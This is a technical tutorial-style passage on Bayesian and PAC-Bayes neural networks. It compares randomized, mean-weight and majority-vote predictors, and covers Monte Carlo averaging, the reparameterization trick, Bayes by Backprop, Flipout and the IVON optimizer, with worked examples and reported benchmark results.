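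Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the Jensen gap, which for a function f of the weights is f(μ) − E_{w∼Q}[f(w)]. When f is the loss, the gap is the loss of the mean-weight network minus the expected loss of the randomized predictor. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, as in logistic regression with log loss, Jensen's inequality makes the gap zero or negative, so the mean-weight network is never worse. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the gap can be positive. In the tanh example, suppose the logistic function converts the network's output to a probability. At x = 2, each of the two good networks has a log loss of 0.323 and the mean-weight network has 0.693, so the gap is +0.370.

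When Q is narrow, a second-order Taylor expansion shows what determines the gap. If f_ii is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i at μ, then

f(μ) − E[f(w)] ≈ −½ Σ σ_i² f_ii.

Training usually moves μ to a point where the training loss curves upward in most directions, so the sum is positive and the mean-weight network has the lower training loss. The difference is small where the loss is flat and shrinks with the square of the standard deviations.

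This explains why guarantees for the mean-weight network involve flatness. If the loss is convex, L(μ) is at most L(Q), so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on L(Q) also bounds L(μ). That bound contains the training-loss difference L̂_S(Q) − L̂_S(μ), which may not go to zero as the dataset grows. The bound of Lemire Paquin and colleagues doesn't require convexity, and for smooth losses all its extra terms vanish as the dataset grows.

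Other methods use the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe one by Neyshabur and colleagues that restricts Q to weights whose scores all differ from the mean network's by less than γ/4, so each margin differs by less than γ/2. If the mean network misclassifies an example, its margin is at most zero, so every network in the restricted Q has a margin below γ/2 on that example. A PAC-Bayes bound on how often draws have such small margins therefore also bounds the mean network's error rate. But gradient descent cannot directly minimize a count of small margins, so training has to use another loss.

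### Certifying one sampled network

A user who wants one fixed network can also draw one from Q and keep it. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for that single network. For a Gaussian Q with mean μ and a prior with mean μ_0, both with the same fixed standard deviation σ for every weight, the distance term in the bound is ‖μ − μ_0‖²/σ². This is twice the KL divergence used in the bound for the randomized predictor.

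Earlier single-draw bounds instead used the logarithm of the ratio Q(w)/Q0(w) at the drawn weights. This term fluctuates during training because it depends on the random noise in the draw. In one setting on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, training with three of the earlier bounds gave certificates between 0.83 and 0.99, while training with the bound of Viallard and colleagues gave 0.109. The test error was about 0.10 in all four cases.

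Viallard and colleagues also compared the certificate for a single drawn network with the one for the randomized predictor. In one MNIST setting, 400 networks drawn from Q had an average test error of 0.0077, with a spread of 0.0002. The certificate was 0.0131 for a single network and 0.0363 for the randomized predictor. The randomized predictor's certificate was higher mostly because it includes an allowance for the error of estimating L̂_S(Q) from 400 networks. With unlimited draws it would be the tighter of the two, since its distance term is half as large and its confidence term is smaller.

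The same approach works for votes. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* starts from a finite set of classifiers and trains a probability distribution over their voting weights. It then draws one set of voting weights and certifies the resulting vote directly, which avoids the factor of two.

### Measured test errors

Two studies trained fully connected networks with 600 units per hidden layer on MNIST and tested three of the rules on the 10,000 test images. Both used a training objective derived from the PAC-Bayes quadratic bound. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the majority vote of 100 draws. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, report results for an ensemble of draws. A random prior has its mean at random initial weights, and a learned prior at the weights of a network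 trained on separate data.

| Study and prior | Randomized | Mean weights | Vote or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, random prior | .0921 | .0558 | .0572 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, learned prior | .0202 | .0186 | .0189 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues, random prior | .292 | .141 | .133 |

With a random prior, a fixed rule makes 38% fewer errors than the randomized predictor in the older study and less than half as many in the newer one. The vote's error is far below its guaranteed limit of twice the randomized predictor's error. With a learned prior, the randomized predictor makes only 16 more mistakes than the mean-weight network on the 10,000 images.

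The choice between the mean weights and the vote matters much less. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report 16 runs on MNIST with Gaussian weights, across two architectures, two priors and four objectives. The mean-weight network made fewer errors than the vote in ten runs, the same number in four and more in two, and the difference was never more than 19 images. The randomized predictor was worse than the mean-weight network in 15 of the 16 runs. In the newer study, the ensemble classified 30 to 80 more images correctly than the mean-weight network for all three objectives. On this dataset, with a Gaussian Q around one trained network, the mean-weight predictor is therefore nearly as accurate as the vote and needs only one forward pass.

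Neither study's cross-entropy figures can be used to test the Jensen comparison. With a random prior, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report a cross-entropy of 0.0268 for the randomized predictor and 0.0007 for the ensemble. When an averaged predictor picks the wrong label, it gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.693, or about 0.060 after the losses are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At an error rate near 5.7%, the average loss would be at least 0.0034, so the ensemble's figure is probably on a different scale.

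By the relation between L(Q) and the error of a fixed classifier from the previous section, the randomized predictor makes its extra mistakes on images that the vote gets right. At least about half of the draws are wrong on images that the vote gets wrong. The reported error rates then imply that, on images that the vote gets right, draws fail between 3.7% and 6.7% of the time with the random prior and between 0.1% and 1.1% of the time with the learned prior.

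These extra mistakes are noise, and they disappear as Q narrows. For the two-weight classifier and the input (1, 2), halving both standard deviations reduces the share of draws that predict "no" from 31% to 17%, and dividing them by ten reduces it to less than one in a million. The mean network and the vote predict "yes" throughout. In the limit of zero standard deviation, every draw is the mean network and all four rules give the same prediction.

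A random prior discourages training from narrowing Q, because moving the means and shrinking the standard deviations both increase the KL divergence. The quadratic objective of García-Pérez and colleagues gave a KL divergence per example of 0.033 and a gap of 0.151 between the randomized and the mean-weight error. Their two other objectives gave higher divergences, 0.052 and 0.065, and smaller gaps, 0.087 and 0.067. The mean of a learned prior is already a good network, with an error of 0.0202 for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, so Q can stay near it with a spread that changes few predictions. When they trained a convolutional network from a random prior with a much weaker KL penalty, the gap fell from 0.0256 to 0.0112.

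## Monte Carlo averaging: how many draws, and at what cost

The averaged predictor and the majority vote are defined over every network in the support of Q, which is too many for any computer to run. The averaged probability p_Q(y|x) is an integral with one dimension per weight.

With a single layer we can avoid most of the work. The score of the two-weight classifier is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal too, and its mean and standard deviation determine the share of "no" predictions. This argument fails with a hidden layer, which applies a nonlinear function to normal scores. The results are no longer normal, and the next layer multiplies them by more random weights, so in general no formula gives the distribution of the final output. Evaluating the network on a grid of weight values is also impractical, because ten values for each of the 139,536 weights in Graves's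 speech network would mean running 10^139,536 networks.

Monte Carlo estimation uses a sample instead. Draw M weight vectors from Q, run the M networks on the input and average their probabilities:

p̂_M(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p(y|x, w_m).

### The probability is unbiased, the log loss is not

The estimate p̂_M is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws is p_Q. Let s be the standard deviation, under Q, of the probability that one network gives to the label. The standard deviation of p̂_M is s/√M, regardless of how many weights the network has. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, s is at most 0.5, so the standard deviation of p̂_M is at most 0.16 with ten draws and at most 0.05 with a hundred. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many draws.

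The expected log loss, by contrast, is too high for any finite M unless all the networks agree, because an underestimate raises −log p̂_M more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon (2022) explain in *PAC^m-Bayes* that this expected loss lies between that of a single draw and that of the exact average, and approaches the latter as M grows. It never increases with M, because an average of M draws is also the average of the M smaller averages that each leave out one draw, and by Jensen's inequality its loss is no higher than the mean of their losses.

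Take the input from the previous section whose correct label gets probability 0.9 from half of the networks and 0.1 from the other half. With one draw the expected loss is 1.204, the figure for the randomized predictor. With two draws, the average is 0.9 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 0.1 a quarter of the time, so the expected loss is 0.949. For large M, a second-order expansion gives

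E[−log p̂_M] ≈ −log p_Q + s²/(2M p_Q²).

Here s is 0.4 and p_Q is 0.5, so the correction is 0.32/M.

| Draws M | Expected log loss | 0.693 + 0.32/M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.204 | 1.013 |
| 2 | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| 4 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.729 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| No limit | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Averaging ten draws gives 93% of the possible improvement over a single draw, and the next 90 add 6%. The excess loss from using finitely many draws has the same sign on every example, so a larger test set does not average it away. Comparing methods with different numbers of draws therefore puts the one with fewer draws at a disadvantage.

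The formula fails when a few networks supply most of the probability. Suppose 1% of the networks assign the correct label probability 0.9 and the rest assign it 0.001. The exact average is 0.010, which gives a loss of 4.61. Ten draws are far too few for such an input, because they miss the rare networks about 90% of the time, and the expected loss rises to 6.47. The formula gives 8.6, which is too high.

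The predicted label usually settles sooner, because extra draws change it only where the networks are nearly evenly split. For the input (1, 2), where 31% of the draws predict "no", a majority vote of three draws returns "no" 23% of the time and a vote of eleven about 9%. A vote with fresh draws can therefore still give different answers to the same input, which a spammer can exploit by resending a message. Using the same M draws for every input removes this randomness, and it takes little storage because the draws can be recreated from a random seed.

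### Averaging probabilities or scores

One could also average the logits, the scores that enter the softmax function, and apply softmax once at the end. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of each label's probability across the networks and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It does not estimate p_Q, however large M is.

Suppose that two networks give label A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.695, but averaging the logits gives 0.89, because the more confident network's extreme logit dominates the average. If A is correct, logit averaging has the lower log loss, 0.12 against 0.36. If A is wrong, it has the higher loss, 2.21 against 1.19. The loss from logit averaging is also never higher than the average loss of the individual draws, since log loss is also convex in the logits.

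Experiments usually average probabilities, as Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) do in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of methods that put distributions over part of a language model's weights. Even for one method that gives a normal distribution over the logits, they draw logits and average the resulting predictions.

### One network per text or one per token

A language model writes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. There are therefore two ways to average over Q, which *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares. Sequence-level averaging computes the probability of the whole text under each network and averages these probabilities. Token-level averaging averages the networks' probabilities for each token and multiplies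 the averages.

Sequence-level and token-level averaging can give very different results. Suppose one network gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.9, and an equally likely network gives each 0.1. The sequence-level probability is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the token-level probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a ten-token answer, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.001. The first token is evidence about which network fits the text, since it is nine times as probable under one as under the other. Sequence-level averaging uses this evidence and gives the second token a probability of 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Token-level averaging weights the networks equally at every token, so it gives more probability to texts that begin as one network would and continue as the other would.

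Sampling text from either kind of average does not require M networks. If one network drawn from Q generates the whole text, the text is an exact sample from the sequence-level average. Drawing a new network for every token gives an exact sample from the token-level average, but it takes much more computation, because a language model normally reuses intermediate results from earlier tokens and these must be recomputed when the weights change. Scoring a given text, searching for the most probable one or measuring how much the networks disagree does require averaging over many draws.

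Daheim and colleagues use the average to choose among candidate translations and summaries, picking the one most similar, on average, to the others. With four networks and 20 candidates per network, pooling all the candidates requires (4 × 20)² = 6,400 comparisons. Comparing each candidate with each network's set separately would take 4 × 20² = 1,600 if all sets shared the same candidates. Token-level averaging produces a single set of 20 and requires 400 comparisons, but it needs all the networks in memory at once and access to their probabilities. Sequence-level averaging needs only the finished texts, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

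Whether sequence-level or token-level averaging worked better depended on how the candidates were produced. For four separately trained networks translating German into English, sampled candidates scored 36.0 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, up to 100) with sequence-level averaging and 34.6 with token-level averaging, which used a quarter of the comparisons. When the candidates came from a search for probable texts instead, sequence-level averaging scored 38.3 and token-level averaging 38.6.

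### Where the gains level off

Averaging a few draws can be worse than running the mean-weight network once. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) trained a Gaussian Q for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that averaging improved on the mean weights only with more than eight draws. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token, so the excess log loss from using only M draws is of order 1/M. If the loss of M draws is L_∞ + c/M, where L_∞ is the loss of the exact average, and the exact average improves on the mean weights by G, then averaging helps once M exceeds c/G. If the break-even point is 8, then 16 draws deliver half of G and 64 deliver seven eighths.

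On images, Shen and colleagues compared predictions from the mean weights with predictions averaged over 64 draws. For a network with 26 million weights on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs), averaging raised accuracy from 77.30% to 77.46% and lowered the log loss from 0.884 to 0.869. On the smaller CIFAR-100 dataset, the log loss of one network fell much further, from 1.284 to 0.912. They found that more draws consistently helped but that the gains leveled off, and they consider the extra computation hard to avoid.

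In 2026, work on fine-tuned language models often uses ten draws. These models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a pretrained weight matrix W_0 fixed and adds the product BA of two much smaller trained matrices. Q stays small when only A is random, or only a few numbers between B and A. Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws for all their sampling methods, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*.

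Zhang and colleagues also found that averaging ten draws improved calibration but not accuracy. Their method gives each adapted layer eight random on/off switches, one for each component of BA, and learns the probability of each switch being on. The single-pass alternative replaces the switches with those probabilities. Over six question-answering datasets, the average accuracy was 85.1% either way, but the average calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 4.1 percentage points with ten draws and 7.4 with one pass. For a Gaussian method called BLoB, using ten draws instead of the mean weights reduced calibration error from 7.7 to 4.7 points and accuracy from 85.3% to 84.5%.

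Accuracy gains also shrink as more separately trained networks are averaged, although these networks are not draws from a single Gaussian. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports accuracy on six datasets of the same kind. Mean accuracy is 87.5% with one adapter, 88.3% with three averaged together, and 88.8% with nine. On several of the datasets, these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

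Estimating the spread of the predictions takes more draws than estimating their average. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) varied the number of draws for a model that predicts the band gap (an electronic property) of porous crystals. The average error stayed near 0.267 electronvolts from 10 draws to 100. They also ranked the crystals by the variance of the draws to see whether the more uncertain predictions had larger errors. The rank correlation between variance and squared error rose from 0.315 with 10 draws to 0.347 with 100, rising fastest before 50. If the outputs are normally distributed, a variance estimated from M draws has a relative error of about √(2/(M − 1)). This is 47% for 10 draws, 20% for 50 and 14% for 100, so a ranking based on 10 draws is very noisy.

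The number of draws needed depends on their purpose. Training typically uses one per step, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use 150,000 to compute a risk certificate.

### Cheaper substitutes for many passes

Samplawski and colleagues ran their ten draws one after another, which kept peak memory the same as for a single pass but made every sampling method much slower. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluation took about ten times as long with BLoB as with ordinary LoRA, and between 4.4 and 7.8 times as long with their own method. Running the draws in parallel takes less time but does not reduce the computation.

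**Random weights in only some layers.** Averaging can take much less computation when only the last layer is random, because the fixed layers run once per input and only the last layer runs M times. If that layer accounts for 1% of the computation, 100 draws take about as much computation as two full passes. A small Q is not enough if its random weights are spread through the network. LoRA adapters, for example, usually sit in every attention layer, so each draw changes the computation from the first layer onward and requires a full pass. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) makes only the output layer of a small language model random and averages the probabilities at every token. With fixed earlier layers, Q doesn't represent uncertainty about the features they compute, so if an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one, each draw makes the same prediction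 for both.

When only the last layer is random and its weights are Gaussian, the scores for each input are exactly normally distributed. If a score has independent weights with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, and the features are φ_i, its mean is m = Σ μ_i φ_i and its variance is v = Σ σ_i² φ_i². With two classes, a standard approximation for the average probability is the logistic function of m/√(1 + πv/8). For a score with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, this gives 0.72, while using only the mean weights gives 0.88. With more classes, the average of the softmax has no closed form, but drawing thousands of score vectors from a known normal distribution takes little compute. Treating only the last layer as random also ignores uncertainty in the features.

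Linearization extends the idea to all layers. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion in the weights around their trained values, so a Gaussian Q again gives normally distributed scores. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) argues that a method that used this approximation to find Q should also predict with the linearized network, because otherwise the predictions come from a different model than the one Q was found for.

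The exact calculation for a linearized network requires one backward pass per class. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) avoids this by drawing a few weight changes and computing their first-order effect on the scores, and finds that far fewer draws than classes suffice. But linearization ignores any effect that is not proportional to the weight change. In a benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, a linearized method was slower than a single ordinary pass, needed by far the most memory on large models, and gave inconsistent results.

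**Passing means and variances through the network.** A program can also carry a mean and a variance for every unit from layer to layer. If an input with mean m and variance v is multiplied by an independent weight with mean μ and variance σ², the product has mean μm and variance μ²v + σ²m² + σ²v. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of calculation, treating the outputs of linear layers as normal and replacing each activation function with a straight line near the mean. The method takes one forward pass without sampling, and the paper applies it to image models and GPT-2.

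A linear approximation of an activation function can be inaccurate. The activation function ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, the unit is active in 46% of draws and its average output is 0.35. The linear approximation at −0.1 is flat, so it gives an output of 0 with no variance. A program that tracks only one variance per unit also ignores correlations between units. Unlike sampling error, these errors do not shrink with more computation.

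**Distillation into one network.** A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities. Its training loss on an input is −Σ p_Q(y|x) log q(y|x), where q is the student's output and the sum runs over the labels. The loss is linear in p_Q, so each training step can use one fresh draw in place of the average and the gradient is still correct on average. After training, a prediction takes one pass. Zhang and colleagues mention this option and note that it requires training an additional model. The student matches the average reliably only on inputs like those it was trained on. A student with an ordinary softmax output also cannot show whether the draws disagreed.

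## Training the distribution by gradient descent

Every rule so far starts from a finished Q. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that define it, usually by minimizing

L̂_S(Q) + η KL(Q||Q0)/n.

The first term is the expected training loss, normally cross-entropy. The second penalizes Q for moving away from the prior Q0, and dividing by the number of examples n weakens this penalty as the dataset grows. The KL weight η scales the penalty, and η = 1 gives the standard variational objective of Bayesian inference. Without the KL term, training would usually shrink the standard deviations towards zero, because random changes to a good set of weights tend to raise the loss.

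### Differentiating an average over random weights

Gradient descent needs the derivative of L̂_S(Q) with respect to every mean μ and standard deviation σ. But the loss of a drawn network depends on its weights, and μ and σ only determine which weights are likely. If a program draws w = 0.4 and computes a loss of 0.18, we can't tell from that calculation how the expected loss would change if μ were slightly larger.

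The reparameterization trick solves this by drawing the noise first. The program takes ε from the standard normal distribution, which does not depend on μ or σ, and then computes w = μ + σε. With ε fixed, a small increase in μ raises w by the same amount, and a small increase in σ changes w by ε times as much. Since the distribution of ε never changes, the derivative of the average loss is the average of the derivatives:

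∂/∂μ E[ℓ(w)] = E[∂ℓ/∂w], and ∂/∂σ E[ℓ(w)] = E[ε ∂ℓ/∂w].

Backpropagation computes the gradient ∂ℓ/∂w for the drawn network. This is also the gradient for the mean, and multiplying it by ε gives the gradient for σ, so one draw yields unbiased estimates of both. Blundell and colleagues prove a general version for any weights that are a differentiable function of some parameters and of noise with a fixed distribution. Exchanging the derivative and the average requires the derivatives to have a finite average, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues note that one has to check this case by case.

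Each standard deviation σ must stay positive, but a gradient step could push it below zero. The usual remedy is to train an unrestricted number ρ and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is always positive. By the chain rule, the gradient for ρ is the gradient for σ times 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)).

### The algorithm

Blundell and colleagues call their method Bayes by Backprop. The version below uses a Gaussian prior with mean μ_0 and standard deviation σ_0. The derivative of the KL formula from the first section is (μ − μ_0)/σ_0² with respect to μ and σ/σ_0² − 1/σ with respect to σ. One training step goes as follows.

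1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Draw an independent standard normal number ε for every weight.
3. Compute σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)) and w = μ + σε.
4. Run the network with the weights w, average the loss over the batch and backpropagate to get g = ∂ℓ/∂w for every weight.
5. Compute the gradient for μ, which is g + (η/n)(μ − μ_0)/σ_0².
6. Compute the gradient for ρ, which is [gε + (η/n)(σ/σ_0² − 1/σ)] / (1 + exp(−ρ)).
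7. Subtract the learning rate times each gradient from μ and ρ, and discard w.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues start Q at the prior, where both KL derivatives are zero, so the first update depends only on the data. If the prior mean is zero, the KL part of step 5 pulls every mean towards zero in proportion to its size. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) point out in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* that this is weight decay, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

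The KL term is often scaled incorrectly. Step 5 divides it by n because step 4 averages the loss over the batch. A program that sums the loss over the batch must instead divide the KL term by the number of batches in one pass through the data. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, recommend starting from one scale or the other, depending on how the software defines its layers. With 250 examples per batch, confusing the two changes η by a factor of 250. In recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence, another possible mistake is to count the KL term once per step. Fortunato and colleagues draw the weights once for the whole sequence and count the KL term once.

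The KL term does not need a closed form. Blundell and colleagues estimate it as log Q(w) − log Q0(w), using the same draw of w, which allows almost any prior. Where they could also compute the closed form, they found that neither version worked better.

### One weight by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight w, with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.5, and the loss is ½(w − 1)². The expected loss is exactly ½((μ − 1)² + σ²). Its derivative is μ − 1 = −1 with respect to μ and σ = 0.5 with respect to σ, so gradient descent should raise μ and lower σ.

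Suppose the program draws ε = 0.8, which makes the weight 0.4. The derivative of the loss is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is also the gradient for μ. The gradient for σ is −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48. A descent step moves μ in the right direction but σ in the wrong one. The mirrored draw, ε = −0.8, errs the other way.

| | Weight | Gradient for μ | Gradient for σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
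| ε = −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 | 1.12 |
| Average of the two | | −1.0 | 0.32 |
| Exact | | −1.0 | 0.50 |

The single-draw gradient for σ is −ε + 0.5ε². Its average is 0.5, the correct value, but its standard deviation is 1.22, and it has the wrong sign whenever ε lies between 0 and 2, which happens in 48% of draws. The gradient for μ is much less noisy, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise from sampling the weights therefore makes the width of Q harder to learn than its center.

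Averaging the mirrored pair removes the noise proportional to ε. For a quadratic loss, the gradient for μ is then exact and the gradient for σ is 0.5ε², which always has the right sign.

The loss alone pushes σ to zero. Suppose the training set has n = 100 such examples, with η = 1 and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Setting the exact gradients of the full objective to zero then gives μ = 100/101 = 0.990 and σ = 1/√(100 + 1) = 0.0995. More examples or a more sharply curved loss would make σ smaller.

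### The original experiments

In 2015, Blundell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers. They compared it with plain gradient descent and with dropout, and tried two priors centered at zero, a single Gaussian and a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. These are the test error rates in percent.

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
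|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

The method's success depended on the prior. With the Gaussian prior, it was no better than plain training and got worse as the network grew. With the mixture prior, it matched dropout, and the difference in the largest network was four images out of 10,000. Each step took about twice as long as a dropout step. Training the prior's parameters by gradient descent made the results worse. The proposed explanation is that a prior has few parameters, so it adapts quickly to the poor weights of early training and then holds the network near them.

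Blundell and colleagues used the trained standard deviations to compress a network. They ranked its 2.4 million weights by |μ|/σ and set the lowest-ranked to zero. The error stayed at 1.24% with 75% of the weights removed, and rose to 1.29% with 95% removed and 1.39% with 98% removed.

They also used random weights to explore. In a simulated task, an agent decides whether to eat mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5 points, eating a poisonous one loses 35 points half of the time and earns 5 otherwise, and refusing earns nothing. An agent that always took the action with the highest reward estimate from an ordinary network refused every mushroom for about the first 1,000 steps, so it learned nothing about eating them. An agent that drew two networks from Q for each decision tried both actions from the start and soon chose almost perfectly. The randomness that made the spam filter exploitable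 helped this agent collect information.

### One draw for a whole batch

Larger batches normally make gradients less noisy, but they do not reduce the noise from sampling the weights if every example in the batch uses the same draw. In the one-weight model, if a batch of 100 identical examples shares the draw ε = 0.8, each example gives the gradient −0.48 for σ, so the average is also −0.48.

Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) analyze this problem in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. For a batch of B examples, the variance of the estimated average loss is

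V/B + C(B − 1)/B,

where V is the variance of one example's loss and C is the covariance between the losses of two examples. A shared draw makes C positive, and the second term then stays near C no matter how large the batch is. The same thing happened to the test error in the section on fresh draws, where keeping one network for all inputs left part of the variance undivided.

Sampling separate weights for every example would make C zero, but it would take too much computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it alone would need B million random numbers. The program would also have to replace one large matrix product, which graphics processors (GPUs) perform very efficiently, with B small ones.

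**Sampling the outputs.** The local reparameterization trick of Kingma and colleagues draws a layer's outputs instead of its weights. With independent normal weights, each output is normal before the nonlinear function is applied, as the previous section explained for the last layer. The program can therefore compute the output's mean and variance and draw it directly.

For the two-weight classifier and the input (1, 2), the score has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. A program can draw the score as 0.2 + 0.41ζ, where ζ is a single standard normal random number, and the classifier still answers "no" 31% of the time. In the large layer, this method uses 1,000 random numbers per example instead of a million.

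Drawing each output directly, instead of drawing the weights, makes the gradient for σ less noisy even for a single example. Drawing the weights feeds 1,000 random numbers into each output, and the small effect of each number on the loss is hard to separate from the effects of the other 999. When the output is drawn directly, all of its randomness comes from one number.

The exact trick requires each example to use each weight only once. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so one draw of the weights should affect all those positions. Drawing each output independently would lose the resulting correlation between outputs. Recurrent networks have the same problem.

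**Flipping signs.** *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) works for these architectures. The batch shares one matrix of weight noise D = σε, but each example gets its own random signs. The program draws a sign s_i (+1 or −1) for each input of the layer and a sign r_j for each output, and multiplies the noise of the weight from input i to output j by s_i r_j. A normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so each example's weights still have exactly the distribution Q. The large layer needs only 2,000 signs per example.

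The layer's output for an input x, before the nonlinear function, is

xμ + ((x∘s)D)∘r,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. All examples use the same two matrices, μ and D, so a GPU can process the batch with two ordinary matrix products. That makes a training step about twice as expensive as with one shared draw. Local reparameterization also needs two products, one for the means and one for the variances.

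Flipout does not remove the noise in the sizes of the entries of D, which the examples still share. The one-weight model shows this in its most extreme form, since a sign flip can produce only ε and −ε. For a batch of 100 identical examples, the standard deviations of the gradients are:

| Scheme | Gradient for μ (exact value −1) | Gradient for σ (exact value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.50 | 1.22 |
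| Flipout | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Separate draws | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Real layers have so many weights that the remaining shared noise hardly matters. Wen and colleagues found that gradient variance in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks fell in inverse proportion to the batch size over the range they tried, as it would with separate draws for each example.

**More draws per step.** The simplest remedy is to repeat steps 2 to 4 with new noise and average the gradients. This works for any network, but each draw takes another forward and backward pass. In the one-weight model, reducing the standard deviation of the gradient for σ to 0.1 takes 150 draws. Blundell and colleagues used up to ten. When training already runs on several GPUs, each can use its own draw without extra computation, as Shen and colleagues suggest. They found that extra draws during training improved the accuracy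 and log loss of an image classifier, though each further draw helped less, and that one draw is often enough.

Fortunato and colleagues instead improve each draw. They draw weights from Q, compute the gradient on the current batch, and shift each weight along it by a separately learned amount. This makes training more stable, but every step needs an additional gradient and a KL term for the shift.

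### IVON: the spread from the curvature

Another approach averages the noisy signal for σ over many training steps. Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), by Shen and colleagues, does this with almost the same bookkeeping as the Adam optimizer. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient g and a running average h of its square, and it takes smaller steps where h is large. In IVON, h is instead a running estimate of the curvature, or second derivative, of the loss.

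To estimate curvature, IVON multiplies the gradient at the drawn weights by ε/σ:

ĥ = ĝε/σ.

If the loss curves upward, the gradient tends to be larger for draws above the mean than for draws below it, so the product is positive on average. For a smooth loss, the product's average over Q equals the average second derivative. In the one-weight model the second derivative is 1, but the draw ε = 0.8 gives ĥ = −0.6 × 0.8/0.5 = −0.96 and ε = −0.8 gives 2.24. These estimates are the σ gradients from the earlier table divided by σ, so they are just as unreliable.

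IVON reduces the noise by averaging its curvature estimates over many steps, keeping a fraction β_2 of the old average at each step. Shen and colleagues report good results with β_2 = 0.99995, which averages over roughly 20,000 steps. In the one-weight model, this would reduce the standard deviation of the curvature estimate from 2.45 to about 0.012, as long as μ and σ barely change over those steps. With β_2 = 0.999 or 0.9999, training sometimes became unstable.

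The table shows the Adam and IVON updates side by side. The vector m holds the weights in Adam and the mean weights in IVON, ĝ is the gradient on the current batch, α is the learning rate and δ is the strength of weight decay. A bar marks an average corrected for starting at zero, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

| | Adam with weight decay (AdamW) | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| Compute ĝ at | m | m + σε |
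| Average gradient | g ← β_1 g + (1 − β_1)ĝ | the same |
| Scale | h ← β_2 h + (1 − β_2)ĝ² | h ← β_2 h + (1 − β_2)ĥ + ½(1 − β_2)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ) |
| New weights | m ← m − αḡ/(√h̄ + c) − αδm | m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ) |
| New spread | none | σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)) |

Like Newton's method for finding a minimum, IVON divides the gradient by the curvature, without the square root used in Adam. The extra term in the update of h keeps negative estimates, such as −0.96, from making h + δ negative, which would leave σ undefined. Adding δ to both sides of the update and rearranging shows that the new value of h + δ is always at least half the old one, so it stays positive.

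The formula for σ follows from the training objective. In the one-weight model, the best σ was 1/√(100 + 1), where 100 is the number of examples times the curvature and 1 is the prior's 1/σ_0². IVON uses the same formula, with λ = n/η and the prior represented by δ = 1/(λσ_0²). In this model λ = 100, h = 1 and δ = 0.01, so σ is again 0.0995. Bayes by Backprop reaches this value through many noisy steps on ρ, while IVON computes it from h.

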